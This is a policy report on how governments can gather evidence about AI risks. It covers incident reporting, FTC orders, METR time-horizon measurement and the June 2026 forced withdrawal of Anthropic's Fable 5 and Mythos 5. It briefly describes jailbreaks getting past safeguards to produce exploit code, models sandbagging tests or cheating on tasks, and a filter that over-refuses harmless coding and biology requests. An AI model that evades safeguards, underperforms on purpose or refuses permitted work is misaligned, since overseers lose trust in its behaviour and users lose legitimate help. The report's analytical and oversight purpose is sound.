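Several organizations keep databases of AI incidents that rely heavily on press reports. The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, tracks incidents that appear in news stories. Xavier regards this as a useful early warning but not a full measure of harm, because media attention varies widely between topics and over time. A jump in reported suicides linked to chatbots could mean more deaths or just more coverage. A database built from news stories would also have contained nothing about the German wiki until Reuters published its article. Even for well-documented misuse such as scams and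 blackmail, Bengio and colleagues found little systematic data on how common or severe it is.

### How the FDA learns about side effects

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already runs the kind of reporting system that chatbots lack. Drug makers must report serious, unexpected side effects within 15 days of learning about them. Makers of medical devices generally have 30 days to report that a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, and hospitals have 10 working days to report such a death. Doctors and patients can also report problems voluntarily. A suspicion is enough to file a report, and the FDA does not treat a report as proof that the product caused the harm.

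The FDA often doesn't know how many people took a drug, so its reviewers look for unusual patterns in the reports it receives. If liver failure appeared in 4% of the reports about one drug and 1% of the reports about all others, they would investigate. Publicity can distort this comparison. After a famous lawsuit over a suicide involving a chatbot, people would probably report more suicides involving that chatbot, whether or not more had happened.

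Little of this applies to ChatGPT. The FDA reviews software that meets the legal definition of a medical device, as National Law Review notes, and whether software meets it depends largely on what the maker intends the software to do. A company that sells a general assistant and tells users it doesn't replace a doctor can usually avoid FDA review. The FDA had not authorized any chatbots designed for mental health care by November 2026, according to GAO. An FDA advisory committee discussed in November 2025 how makers of AI mental health products should monitor them after release, but the discussion created no duty for makers of general chatbots.

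Congress could cover them without classifying chatbots as devices, by requiring large chatbot companies to report any death or serious injury they learn about and hospitals to report suspected cases. Classifying every chatbot as a device would also work, but it could require FDA review of products that people mostly use for homework and email.

The reporting forms would have to change too. A batch number identifies a drug, but a chatbot can give two people different answers to the same question on the same day, so a useful report would need the model version, the date and, if the patient agreed, the relevant part of the conversation.

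Doctors would also have to ask patients about chatbots, as they now ask about medicines. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* (2026) covers a lawsuit over treatment advice a man received. Doctors who saw a patient in a mental health crisis might never learn that a chatbot was involved unless they asked.

### Why a count of cases isn't enough

Suppose 10 million people use a chatbot, and 1 in 10,000 people die of a certain cause each year. Even if the chatbot has no effect, about 1,000 users will die of that cause each year. Some will have talked to the chatbot shortly beforehand, and their families may understandably blame it. A list of all 1,000 cases would not be evidence that the chatbot had killed anyone.

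Now suppose the chatbot raises each user's risk by a tenth. About 1,100 users will die, and the extra 100 deaths will look just like the others. Officials can detect the excess only if they know how many people use the chatbot and how many deaths to expect among them.

Ordinary variation could hide a smaller effect. If the chatbot caused 20 deaths, the expected total would be 1,020, but even if it caused none, the total would reach at least that number by chance in about one year out of four. For comparison, AI companies faced at least 20 wrongful death suits by June 2026, according to MLex (2026), a news service that covers regulation.

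Even if officials knew the number of users, they could misread a count of 1,100. A harmless chatbot could produce the same count if it attracted lonelier people whose risk was already 10% higher. To tell whether the chatbot raised the risk, researchers need a comparison group, such as nonusers of similar age and health. They could learn more when a company changes its chatbot for some randomly chosen users before the rest. Any later difference between the groups would probably come from the change, but only the company knows who was in each group.

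### What OpenAI's figures add

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, so that was roughly 1.2 million people a week. No outside source could have produced this number, which shows how often ChatGPT has a chance to help or harm someone in danger. Someone who looked only at lawsuits would think these conversations were far rarer.

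OpenAI also said that its updated model responded as the company wanted in 91% of test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version. OpenAI chose hard cases for the test, so the remaining 9% can't be used to estimate how many of the 1.2 million users received a response the company didn't want.

Outsiders can't check how well OpenAI's detector works, and small errors matter a lot when what it looks for is rare. If it wrongly flagged one ordinary user in 1,000, those users would make up about two-thirds of the published figure. It could also miss many people who hint at their plans without stating them.

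The weekly figure also doesn't show how many people are affected over a year. The yearly figure would be 0.15% of users if the same people showed these signs every week, and about 7.8% if they were different people each week. National surveys find that roughly 1.4% of American adults make a suicide plan in a year, which falls between the two. So even if OpenAI's detector were perfect and its users were all American adults, nobody could tell from this number whether users were more suicidal than other people. It also can't be used to determine how the chatbot affected the people who showed these signs, or whether they survived.

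OpenAI could answer some of these questions by letting an outside team label a random sample of conversations, with names removed, and compare its labels with the detector's. Learning what happened to the users would require matching accounts to death records, which is much more intrusive and would need strict privacy rules.

### The FTC's orders to chatbot companies

The FTC has already demanded some of the missing numbers. In September 2025 it voted 3-0 to send orders to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI under section 6(b) of the FTC Act. According to the FTC's announcement, that section allows wide-ranging studies with no specific law enforcement purpose. The orders are still compulsory. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), a company can ask the FTC to narrow or cancel an order, but the agency can go to court if the company doesn't comply.

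FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* (2025) gave each company 45 days to answer, with an official swearing to the answers. Among other things, the companies had to provide:

- the number of American users each month, by age group, and how long they spent chatting;
- the number of complaints each month, by topic and age group;
- any research they knew of on links between their products and harm, including other people's;
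- the safety measures they had considered but rejected, and why;
- documents about harms that employees had raised concerns about.

With complaints and user numbers for the same months, the FTC can calculate complaints per million users, which outsiders can't do. The rejected safety measures could show whether a company knew of a fix but decided it would reduce use of the product too much.

The orders distinguish children from adults but put everyone aged 25 or older into one group, so the required figures won't show whether an 80-year-old faces different risks from a 30-year-old. In February 2026 the leaders of the Senate's aging committee, Scott and Gillibrand (2026), wrote to the FTC with concerns about chatbots' effects on older adults and people with disabilities.

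The FTC also still relies on the companies for this information. Answering under oath discourages lying, but a company can't provide a study it never did. The orders don't call for a comparison with people who don't use chatbots, so the FTC would need other data to estimate how many additional harms the chatbots caused.

The FTC had published no report by early December 2026. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told MLex in June that the companies were cooperating and data was arriving, and that he expected to release the report "sometime next year". That would be quick, because such studies usually take about five years. Ferguson hopes the report will help Congress and state legislators, but at least seven states have already restricted how chatbots interact with minors.

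Some people have tried to get the FTC's evidence sooner. In January 2026 a law firm that had represented a mother in a lawsuit over her 14-year-old son's suicide asked for the agency's internal assessments of harm to children, according to Law Street Media's *A New Wave of Litigation Over AI Chatbots*.

The FTC subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic as part of an investigation separate from its chatbot study. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026) reported that the agency confirmed the investigation on September 30. The investigation examines whether companies broke consumer protection law, and a source cited in The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms* expects it to cover AI systems that escape their makers' control. Ferguson told MLex, "I don't want to learn about the market through enforcement,"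 which suggests he wants the chatbot study finished before he brings cases over companion chatbots.

### Testing products from outside

Researchers who download an open model can remove its safeguards by training it further, and can rerun exactly the same version years later to check a disputed result. If they find a dangerous ability in an open model, the best closed models very probably have it too. Closed models may also have dangerous abilities that open models lack, because open models tend to be less capable. Testing open models is especially important because developers get no records from people who run the models on their own computers, so even a willing developer couldn't report the harm.

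Closed products are harder to study, but academics have found serious faults in them through ordinary accounts. In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which draws on a user's medical records. An independent evaluation found that it understated the urgency of 52% of emergency scenarios, according to HIFA's *The risks of AI-generated health advice*, which quotes a medical journal. Public Health Post's *When Health Advice Comes With No Waiting Room*, apparently describing the same evaluation, reports that the chatbot judged 93% of routine cases correctly but only 35.2% of non-urgent ones, for which it often suggested unnecessary care.

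The chatbot's crisis messages were also unreliable. According to *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, from the AAFP, an association of family doctors, the messages were less likely to appear when a suicidal user had named a method than when the user had not. A company could fix that fault within weeks if someone pointed it out.

Testing a chatbot by itself can miss what goes wrong when people use it. In a *Nature Medicine* study, researchers gave people medical scenarios to work through with chatbots. The chatbots alone named a relevant condition about 95% of the time, but people using them did so less than 35% of the time, no better than people who didn't use chatbots. OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026) explains that many users don't know how to get good answers from a chatbot.

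None of these studies measures how many people get hurt. Researchers found half of the chatbot health answers they audited "somewhat" or "highly" problematic, but they had written the questions to stress-test the models, according to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*. Ordinary questions would probably produce fewer bad answers.

The ChatGPT Health evaluation also doesn't show how often users describe emergencies. OpenAI says more than 40 million people a day consult ChatGPT about health. Suppose ChatGPT handles emergencies as badly as ChatGPT Health did in the evaluation. If one in 1,000 of those people described an emergency, about 20,000 a day would get advice that was not urgent enough. If only one in 100,000 did, the number would be about 200. OpenAI could narrow that range from its own records, though it still wouldn't know how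 many people followed the advice.

### A safe harbor for researchers

Companies' terms of service discourage some of this work because they commonly forbid users to bypass safeguards, which researchers have to do to test them. A researcher who breaks the terms can lose the account, and may fear a lawsuit under the main federal hacking law or a copyright provision against getting around digital locks. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) proposed that Congress protect people who test AI products in good faith. More than 350 researchers and advocates had called for similar protection that March.

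A safe harbor would protect researchers who follow set rules from being sued or banned for the testing itself. Companies already make similar promises to people who look for ordinary security flaws. They could extend these promises voluntarily, but several told Klyman and colleagues that they would not change their policies until the government required it. The memo also recommends that Congress pay rewards for finding unsafe behavior and require companies to share data about their AI systems with researchers.

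The two legal threats need separate fixes. In October 2024, the Copyright Office declined to recommend an exemption for AI research, partly because it attributed the researchers' problem to companies' control of their own platforms. An exemption wouldn't have stopped companies from closing researchers' accounts.

A company can reasonably object that it can't tell a researcher asking for help with a pathogen from a terrorist posing as a researcher. Klyman and colleagues reply that safety testing adds no risk because adversaries will find the same flaws, but publishing a working jailbreak would help people who couldn't have found it themselves. The rules could require researchers to register a project in advance, keep dangerous answers private and give the company time to fix a flaw.

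Much academic testing, including the ChatGPT Health evaluation, happens without legal protection, so the terms don't stop everyone, but they are more likely to deter researchers without connections to the companies. Money is another obstacle. In *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, Hatheway (2026) argues that academics rely on corporate partnerships for computing power, which shapes the questions they ask. Because a safe harbor would not end that dependence, she also wants independent institutes with their own computers and stable funding.

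### Evidence that arrives after the damage

Much of this evidence comes only after someone has been hurt, and it rarely proves that AI was responsible. Officials therefore can't use it as a warning of an irreversible disaster, such as an engineered pandemic or a severe loss of control. For these dangers, they have to rely on tests, controlled experiments and warning signs from smaller failures.

Incident reports are more useful against cyberattacks, because attackers reuse methods and one hospital's report can protect the next. But they don't help the first victim, and if an attack hit hundreds of hospitals on the same day, a report filed within 72 hours would come too late for most of them.

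Late evidence of self-harm, dependence and bad medical advice is tolerable because companies can still protect later users. But in the hypothetical example, each year of delay would mean another 100 deaths.

Officials also don't need proof of cause before they act. By July 1999, a federal reporting system had received 15 reports of a dangerous bowel blockage in babies who had been given a new vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhea. The CDC calculated that chance alone would produce 14 to 16 cases in the week after vaccination. Because such reporting systems usually miss many cases, the CDC still recommended suspending the vaccine while it investigated. Comparisons with unvaccinated babies soon confirmed that the blockage was more common after vaccination, and the manufacturer withdrew the vaccine that October.

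Researchers could make those comparisons because clinics keep records of who has been vaccinated. Nobody outside the companies has a similar record of who used a chatbot, when, and which version. Without one, officials who received 15 worrying reports could still ask a company to change its chatbot, but it would be much harder for them to find out whether they had been right to ask.

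## Keeping information current as AI changes

Chatbots can change while people are studying them, a difficulty that officials studying the rotavirus vaccine did not face. The fourth premise requires information to be timely as well as accurate, so it could fail even if every test were sound.

### How METR measures progress

The best-known measure of how fast models are improving comes from the nonprofit METR. It hires skilled professionals to do tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then has an AI agent try each task six times and fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the time a person needed. The agent's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which the curve gives it a 50% chance of success.

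The name is misleading, because a two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate that defines the horizon is also an average across tasks, and an agent's success rate can vary widely among tasks of the same length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

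*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. That increase over 20 months averages one doubling every 4.2 months, so the recent pace seems a little faster, though the change of tasks makes this comparison rough.

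METR also finds capabilities getting harder to measure, partly because it keeps running out of difficult tasks. In January, METR (2026) had 31 tasks that would take a person eight hours or more, but it had timed people on only five and relied on estimates for the rest. By May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. A 27-hour task takes a specialist more than three working days. If the trend continues for another year, the equivalent task will take nearly seven working weeks, and METR would have to pay several people to attempt it.

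The estimates become unstable with so few hard tasks. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the example of a model whose time horizon could plausibly have been anywhere from 5 to 66 hours, a gap equal to more than a year of progress at the current rate. In March, METR (2026) reported that fixing one modeling mistake had cut its estimates of recent models' time horizons by up to 20%.

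Progress on tasks that require judgment is even harder to measure, because no program can check the answers. For example, METR asked models to score philosophical arguments, and the models did worse than people. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

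### How quickly a finding goes out of date

If horizons double every 3.6 months, the length of task that models can handle grows by a factor of 2^(t/3.6) in t months. The table applies this formula to some federal timetables. The last column instead uses the slower rate that METR originally found for 2019 to 2025, a doubling about every seven months.

| Time | What takes that long | Growth at the current rate | Growth at the older rate |
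|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | The longest review under Executive Order 14409 | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
| 6 months | The deadline for Commerce to write the FRONTIER Act's licensing rules | 3.2 times | 1.8 times |
| 12 months | The gap between the Act's compliance audits, or one budget year | 10 times | 3.3 times |
| 24 months | A plausible wait for the Act's first verification report | 100 times | 11 times |

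So a 30-day review would leave information only slightly out of date, but a yearly audit could describe models very different from the company's current ones. Budget delays are worse than the table suggests, because federal agencies usually start planning about 18 months before a fiscal year begins. At the current rate, horizons would grow 32-fold in that time. An agency that asked for enough money to test models on day-long tasks would need to test them on six-week tasks by the time the money arrived.

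The reliability of these figures depends on the trend, which depends partly on the choice of tasks. When METR updated its set of tasks in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The pace could also change. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that by October 2026 the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed about 80% of the speedup to AI's help with the research. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano think that higher spending and other inputs explain much of the speedup. If they are right, progress could slow when spending slows.

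A tenfold increase in time horizon also doesn't always mean the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data on 26 models and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

The technology writer Ramez Naam makes a more basic objection, that METR's tasks are much tidier than real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he calculates from company data that agents succeed 80% of the time on research tasks of only about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates of this task length based on benchmarks are more than 30 times higher. Naam is probably right that benchmark horizons greatly overstate what agents can do in an ordinary job.

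But real work is also changing quickly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents completed 23% of two-to-four-hour research tasks in March and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks in October. Since they did better on tasks twice as long, the length they could handle at a given success rate had more than doubled in seven months. At METR's rate, it would have almost quadrupled.

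Task length is also a poor measure of danger. A model that can do tasks ten times as long is not ten times as likely to help someone make a pathogen. The danger might hardly change if hands-on skill is still the obstacle, or it might jump when a model can do the last step that attackers couldn't manage. METR's tasks are closest to hacking and provide almost no evidence about bad medical advice.

A finding that AI can do something dangerous can stay true longer than a finding that it cannot. If testers show that a downloadable model can break into a small company's network, the finding remains true for as long as anyone has a copy. A finding that no model can do something may hold only until the next release.

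### Acting before the evidence is in

AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Bengio and colleagues call the result an "evidence dilemma," in which governments risk needless or useless rules if they act early and risk harm if they wait for proof.

Waiting for a better study, the usual answer to a dilemma like this, may not help with AI. A year-long trial can be excellent and still describe models that are a year old when it ends, so officials who insist on conclusive evidence about current models may never get it.

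Researchers disagree about how much proof officials should demand. In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (2025), Bommasani, Arora and colleagues argue that scientific understanding should guide AI policy, and that policy should help produce evidence faster. Their case is strong, because rules based on hype can burden useful products and use up the political will needed for better rules. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell also value evidence, but warn that too high a standard leads governments to neglect the risks that are hardest to study. They also point out that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used calls for more evidence to delay regulation.

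The two papers' positions are closer than their titles suggest. Casper and colleagues list 15 regulatory goals that would help governments find and study risks, and Bommasani and colleagues also want governments to help produce evidence. (Bommasani and Casper both helped write the report by Bengio and colleagues.) The two groups disagree mainly about who should bear the burden of uncertainty while evidence is still coming in.

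In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026), a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, goes further. He argues that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI without noticing, for example because chips have spread too widely to track or someone has released a dangerous model that nobody can recall. He therefore recommends acting early to keep the option open. This is a good reason to worry about irreversible steps, but the argument could be used to justify early action at any time. If nobody can tell when governments will lose this ability, someone can always say that they are about to, whatever the evidence.

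A sensible compromise is to require less evidence to measure a risk than to restrict a product. If a testing requirement proves unnecessary, Congress can repeal it, and the main loss is some money and staff time. Banning a useful model does much more harm, so officials should have better evidence before imposing a ban.

### Ways to stay current

A permanent testing staff is the most direct way to keep up. METR has about 30 people, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, and a round of its time horizon tests typically takes at least one or two weeks, which would fit within the 30-day review. If each person cost $300,000 a year including overhead, a federal team of that size would cost $9 million, more than half of CAISI's funding this year. The main weakness of a permanent team is that it can keep running familiar tests after they stop being informative. Even METR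 says it lacks the capacity to test every important model.

The government would also have to pay enough to keep these people. The standard federal pay scale tops out just under $200,000 a year. Paying 30 specialists $200,000 more each would add $6 million a year, which is small compared with the harm a bad decision about a frontier model could cause. But developers can still outbid the government, especially by offering shares. Well-paid testers may also leave if the work becomes too political, and CAISI's second-most-recent director held the job for only four days.

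Regulators also need a way to choose which models to test. President Biden's 2023 order used training compute, the number of computing operations used to train a model. Compute is easy to check, and a developer knows it before training starts. However, developers keep finding more efficient methods. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 every year. If one model barely crosses the threshold, an equally capable model trained a year later might fall below it and escape review.

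A trigger based on capability avoids this problem but requires a week or two of testing for each candidate model. Its main weakness is that nobody can apply it until the model exists. A model may also recognize the test or underperform on purpose. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. But Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that this covers only the first stage of training. On OpenAI's own graph, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 are close together despite almost three years of progress between them, so a trigger based on perplexity would have missed most of that progress. It is probably best to use a low compute threshold as an easy first filter, then use capability tests to determine which models need a full review.

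Another option is to give findings an expiry date. In the earlier example with invented numbers, a clean result from the better test left a 2.4% chance that a model was dangerous, and release made sense while the chance stayed below 5%. Suppose officials also rely on that result for the model's successors, and the chance of danger doubles every six months. It would reach 5% after just over six months, and the result should expire by then. Halving that period would double the cost of testing. The main weakness is that any date is partly a guess, and an overworked agency will be tempted to renew old findings without repeating the tests. Warnings about a model that people can still use should not expire.

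Continuous reporting by developers would be cheaper for the government because it would mostly need people to read the reports. OpenAI argues that developers should have to track and publicly report signs of recursive self-improvement. But officials would again depend on the developers' own figures, which someone would have to check.

METR's work at Anthropic is the best example so far of such a check. METR published its results only a week after the visit ended. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Anthropic is also giving six METR staff "employee-like" access, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), but this kind of access depends on company policy.

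AI could help testers keep pace. METR already uses language models to flag runs in which an agent may have cheated, and people then review those runs. Designing good tests is harder. When METR asked models to design tests, its staff found none of the results useful, although they rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 as borderline, up from clearly below standard a year earlier.

These tools could be expensive. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October at list prices. If 30 federal testers each used that much on 250 working days a year, the annual bill would be $18 million, more than CAISI's whole budget. Testers would need much less for routine work, and developers might offer free credits, as they do to METR. The tools' main weakness is that the best ones come from the companies being tested, and a model may have the same blind spots as the model it is examining.

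If money is short, staff should come first, because all the other methods need someone competent to interpret the results.

### Whether the government will always be too late

Someone could accept all this and still think that federal knowledge of AI will always be out of date, because Congress takes years to pass a law, developers replace their models within months, and the people who build a model will always see it first. They might conclude that officials would do better to leave decisions to the companies.

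The government will never be as well informed as the developers, but officials only need to know enough for the decision in front of them. For many decisions, older information is good enough. A legislator deciding whether every DNA supplier should have to screen its orders is choosing a rule that would last for years and doesn't depend on which chatbot is best this month. Six-month-old findings would do, together with a reasonable estimate of how models will change. Regulators have a year to decide whether to extend relief for companies overwhelmed by AI-assisted hackers, so a quarterly count of attacks would be recent enough.

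Deciding whether to delay a particular release requires much more recent information, because the decision depends on that model and has to be made within weeks. Testers can provide this for hacking risks if they get access to the model on time, but for biological risks they would have to combine quick tests with older evidence about what novices can do.

The objection is strongest for models a company hasn't released. If one escapes, officials can't respond until the developer notices and calls them. Officials would also respond late if AI sharply accelerated a company's research and they learned of it from a report six months later. Agreeing on controls in advance, as Xavier suggests, would save some time, but officials would still need someone with access to the company to tell them when a warning sign appeared.

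## Whether better information leads to better decisions

The fifth premise is that the benefits of independent government information exceed its costs. This is false if officials ignore accurate findings, or if the information lets them do more harm than it helps them prevent. The best recent test is the withdrawal of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, the first time the US government forced a frontier model off the market.

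### The withdrawal

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. The two share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to everyone, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to the company said that Anthropic had told the government about the launch several times and that officials had not objected.

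Researchers at Amazon soon found a way to phrase requests that got past some of Fable's safeguards. The model then identified software flaws and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned this to White House officials on June 11 during a call about another subject, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading company's models. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios. The White House asked the NSA to help review the problem, and the agency replied that Fable's safeguards could be removed, according to *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026).

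At about 1 p.m. on June 12, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down. At 5:21 p.m. the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick placing the models under export controls, which meant it needed government approval before any foreign national could use them. US officials treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, and by about 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone.

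On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organizations. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1, after 19 days. Anthropic had added a filter that it said blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time.

### Two accounts of the same evidence

Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details and that officials had described their evidence only verbally. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued that night, argued that the technique had turned up a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find without any jailbreak. In Anthropic's later tests, eight less capable models, including two from OpenAI and one from China, all produced the same demonstration of how to exploit the flaw.

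Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the researchers had asked questions any defender would ask. She thought the government's response was far out of proportion. Anthropic chose to show her the report, so her opinion is informed but may not be typical of experts.

The government's defenders mostly talk about Anthropic's attitude. According to Fortune (2026), David Sacks, who still advises the administration, said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to act and that officials imposed the controls reluctantly. Sacks also denied that the controls were connected to Anthropic's earlier dispute with the Pentagon. In the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions*, he accused the company of putting its consumer product ahead of safety. A source familiar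 with the government's thinking told Axios that none of this would have happened if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access.

The two sides even disagree about how long they talked. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act* reports that officials spent around 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily, but a source familiar with Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the ultimatum came without warning. If officials did spend 24 hours trying, they must have started almost as soon as Jassy called.

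The NSA may have been right that someone could bypass Fable's safeguards, and Anthropic may also have been right that the bypass produced nothing an attacker couldn't get elsewhere. The danger of leaving Fable online depended much more on the second finding than the first. It also depended on whether the same technique would unlock more dangerous help, and that possibility is the strongest argument for the government's caution. Anthropic replied that no tester had found a jailbreak that worked broadly, but this was the company's assurance about its own product.

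At the time, there was no agreed way to grade a jailbreak. Anthropic has since proposed scoring one by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique would score low on the first two. A federal tester could probably have checked that evidence on other public models in a day or less.

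### What an independent test would have changed

Officials seem to have worried about more than the jailbreak. If the jailbreak had been their only concern, a neutral finding that weaker models could do the same things would have removed most of the reason for the order. But the order also covered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards to bypass and went only to trusted partners. One official said Fable had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defenses, according to Axios reporting quoted in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. Another told Axios that any model as capable as Mythos would have to go through the administration first.

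The NSA had also been pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out, according to a *Washington Post* report cited by Herrera and Nolan. Officials had approved a list of 111 organizations that could use an earlier version of Mythos, and Anthropic later told the officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company had quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked.

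No test of Amazon's technique would have changed the minds of officials with these concerns. They resemble the people in the earlier example with invented numbers who start out so worried that they favor delay even after a clean result. These officials needed to know how much damage a model like Mythos could do to federal networks, how long it would take to strengthen those networks, and who already had access.

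On one reading of the episode, officials lacked a neutral test they could trust. Their evidence came from Amazon, which both invests in Anthropic and competes with it, and the rebuttal came from Anthropic, whose product was at stake. The NSA had only hours to respond. Executive Order 14409 was ten days old, and its testing framework was not due until August. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the administration did not seem to know what would make it comfortable with the broad release of such a model.

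The other reading is that the government had a testing unit but made the decision without it. CAISI had apparently tested the model days earlier, and its director at the time, Chris Fall, had reportedly been briefed on what the model could do. Anthropic says the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private firms also took part in attacks on Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch. But according to Transformer, none of the seven officials Politico named as taking part in the early discussions worked for CAISI. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic the following Monday, when the models had been offline for more than two days.

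The sequence of events favors the second reading. However, two of the seven officials came from the Commerce Department and could have passed on CAISI's results. CAISI may also have measured the model's hacking skill without trying anything like Amazon's technique, in which case the government did lack the test it needed. Outsiders can't tell because CAISI published nothing about the model, which also meant that no one could cite its findings for or against the order.

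CAISI's work may have had more influence once the models were offline. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. That would be an awkward finding for the government, since the old safeguards were the ones that had alarmed it, but only Anthropic's summary is public. Transformer reported that Bessent and White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on reopening access, so politics mattered too, and the test results may not have decided the outcome.

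The settlement also had a downside for users. Anthropic acknowledged that the new filter blocked more harmless coding requests, and some users complained that Fable had become worse at coding and refused basic biology questions, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. If eight weaker models could already do what the filter was meant to stop, these users got a less useful model in exchange for very little safety.

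A better-funded CAISI would not by itself have prevented any of this, because nobody had to ask for its findings. Congress could require a written technical finding to support any order to withdraw a model. The finding would have to compare the model with others already on the market. In an emergency, officials could supply it up to 72 hours after the order, which would lapse if they missed the deadline. In June, the deadline would have fallen on the Monday when Fall was meeting Anthropic, and customers might have lost Fable for a weekend instead of 19 days. Officials whose real concern was foreign access or weak federal networks would have had to say so and give evidence.

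Seeing a model before release can also allow a milder decision. OpenAI showed officials its plans for GPT-5.6 in advance and, at their request, released it on June 26 to only a small group of partners. The administration cleared a broad launch by July 8, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. OpenAI's other customers waited about 12 days, but nobody lost a product they already relied on. Officials had advance notice of Fable too, so notice alone doesn't guarantee a milder decision. Transformer reported that CAISI played only a minor part in the GPT-5.6 decision.

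### The dangers of giving officials this information

Even if officials used every finding wisely, someone could steal the findings from federal systems, the risk the Congressional Research Service raised. Other government secrets have been stolen. In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools widely attributed to the NSA, and the WannaCry attack, which used one of them, disrupted British hospitals.

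The best reply is that developers already hold the same secrets, and officials worry about theft from them as well. A federal copy would give thieves another target. Testers could reduce the risk by working on the developer's computers, leaving the model's weights there, and storing their conclusions separately from any working attack. Anthropic has promised government testers staff and computing power, which would make this easier. Testers would then depend more on the developer for access, so they would need a legal right to keep working if it objected to their findings.

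#### Pressure on companies the White House dislikes

Several critics think the administration could use its control over models to punish its opponents. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, cites a dispute before June in which Anthropic insisted on contract terms barring the use of its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The administration responded by telling agencies to stop using Anthropic's models and labeling the company a "supply chain risk". The think tank also imagines an administration secretly giving its own party early access to a new model before an election, or holding back one company's model while a competitor the president had invested in released its own.

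Executive Order 14409 never defines the "trusted partners" it rewards with early access to new models. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* argues that large companies with friends in the White House could therefore shape the rules in their own favor, while smaller ones struggled to qualify.

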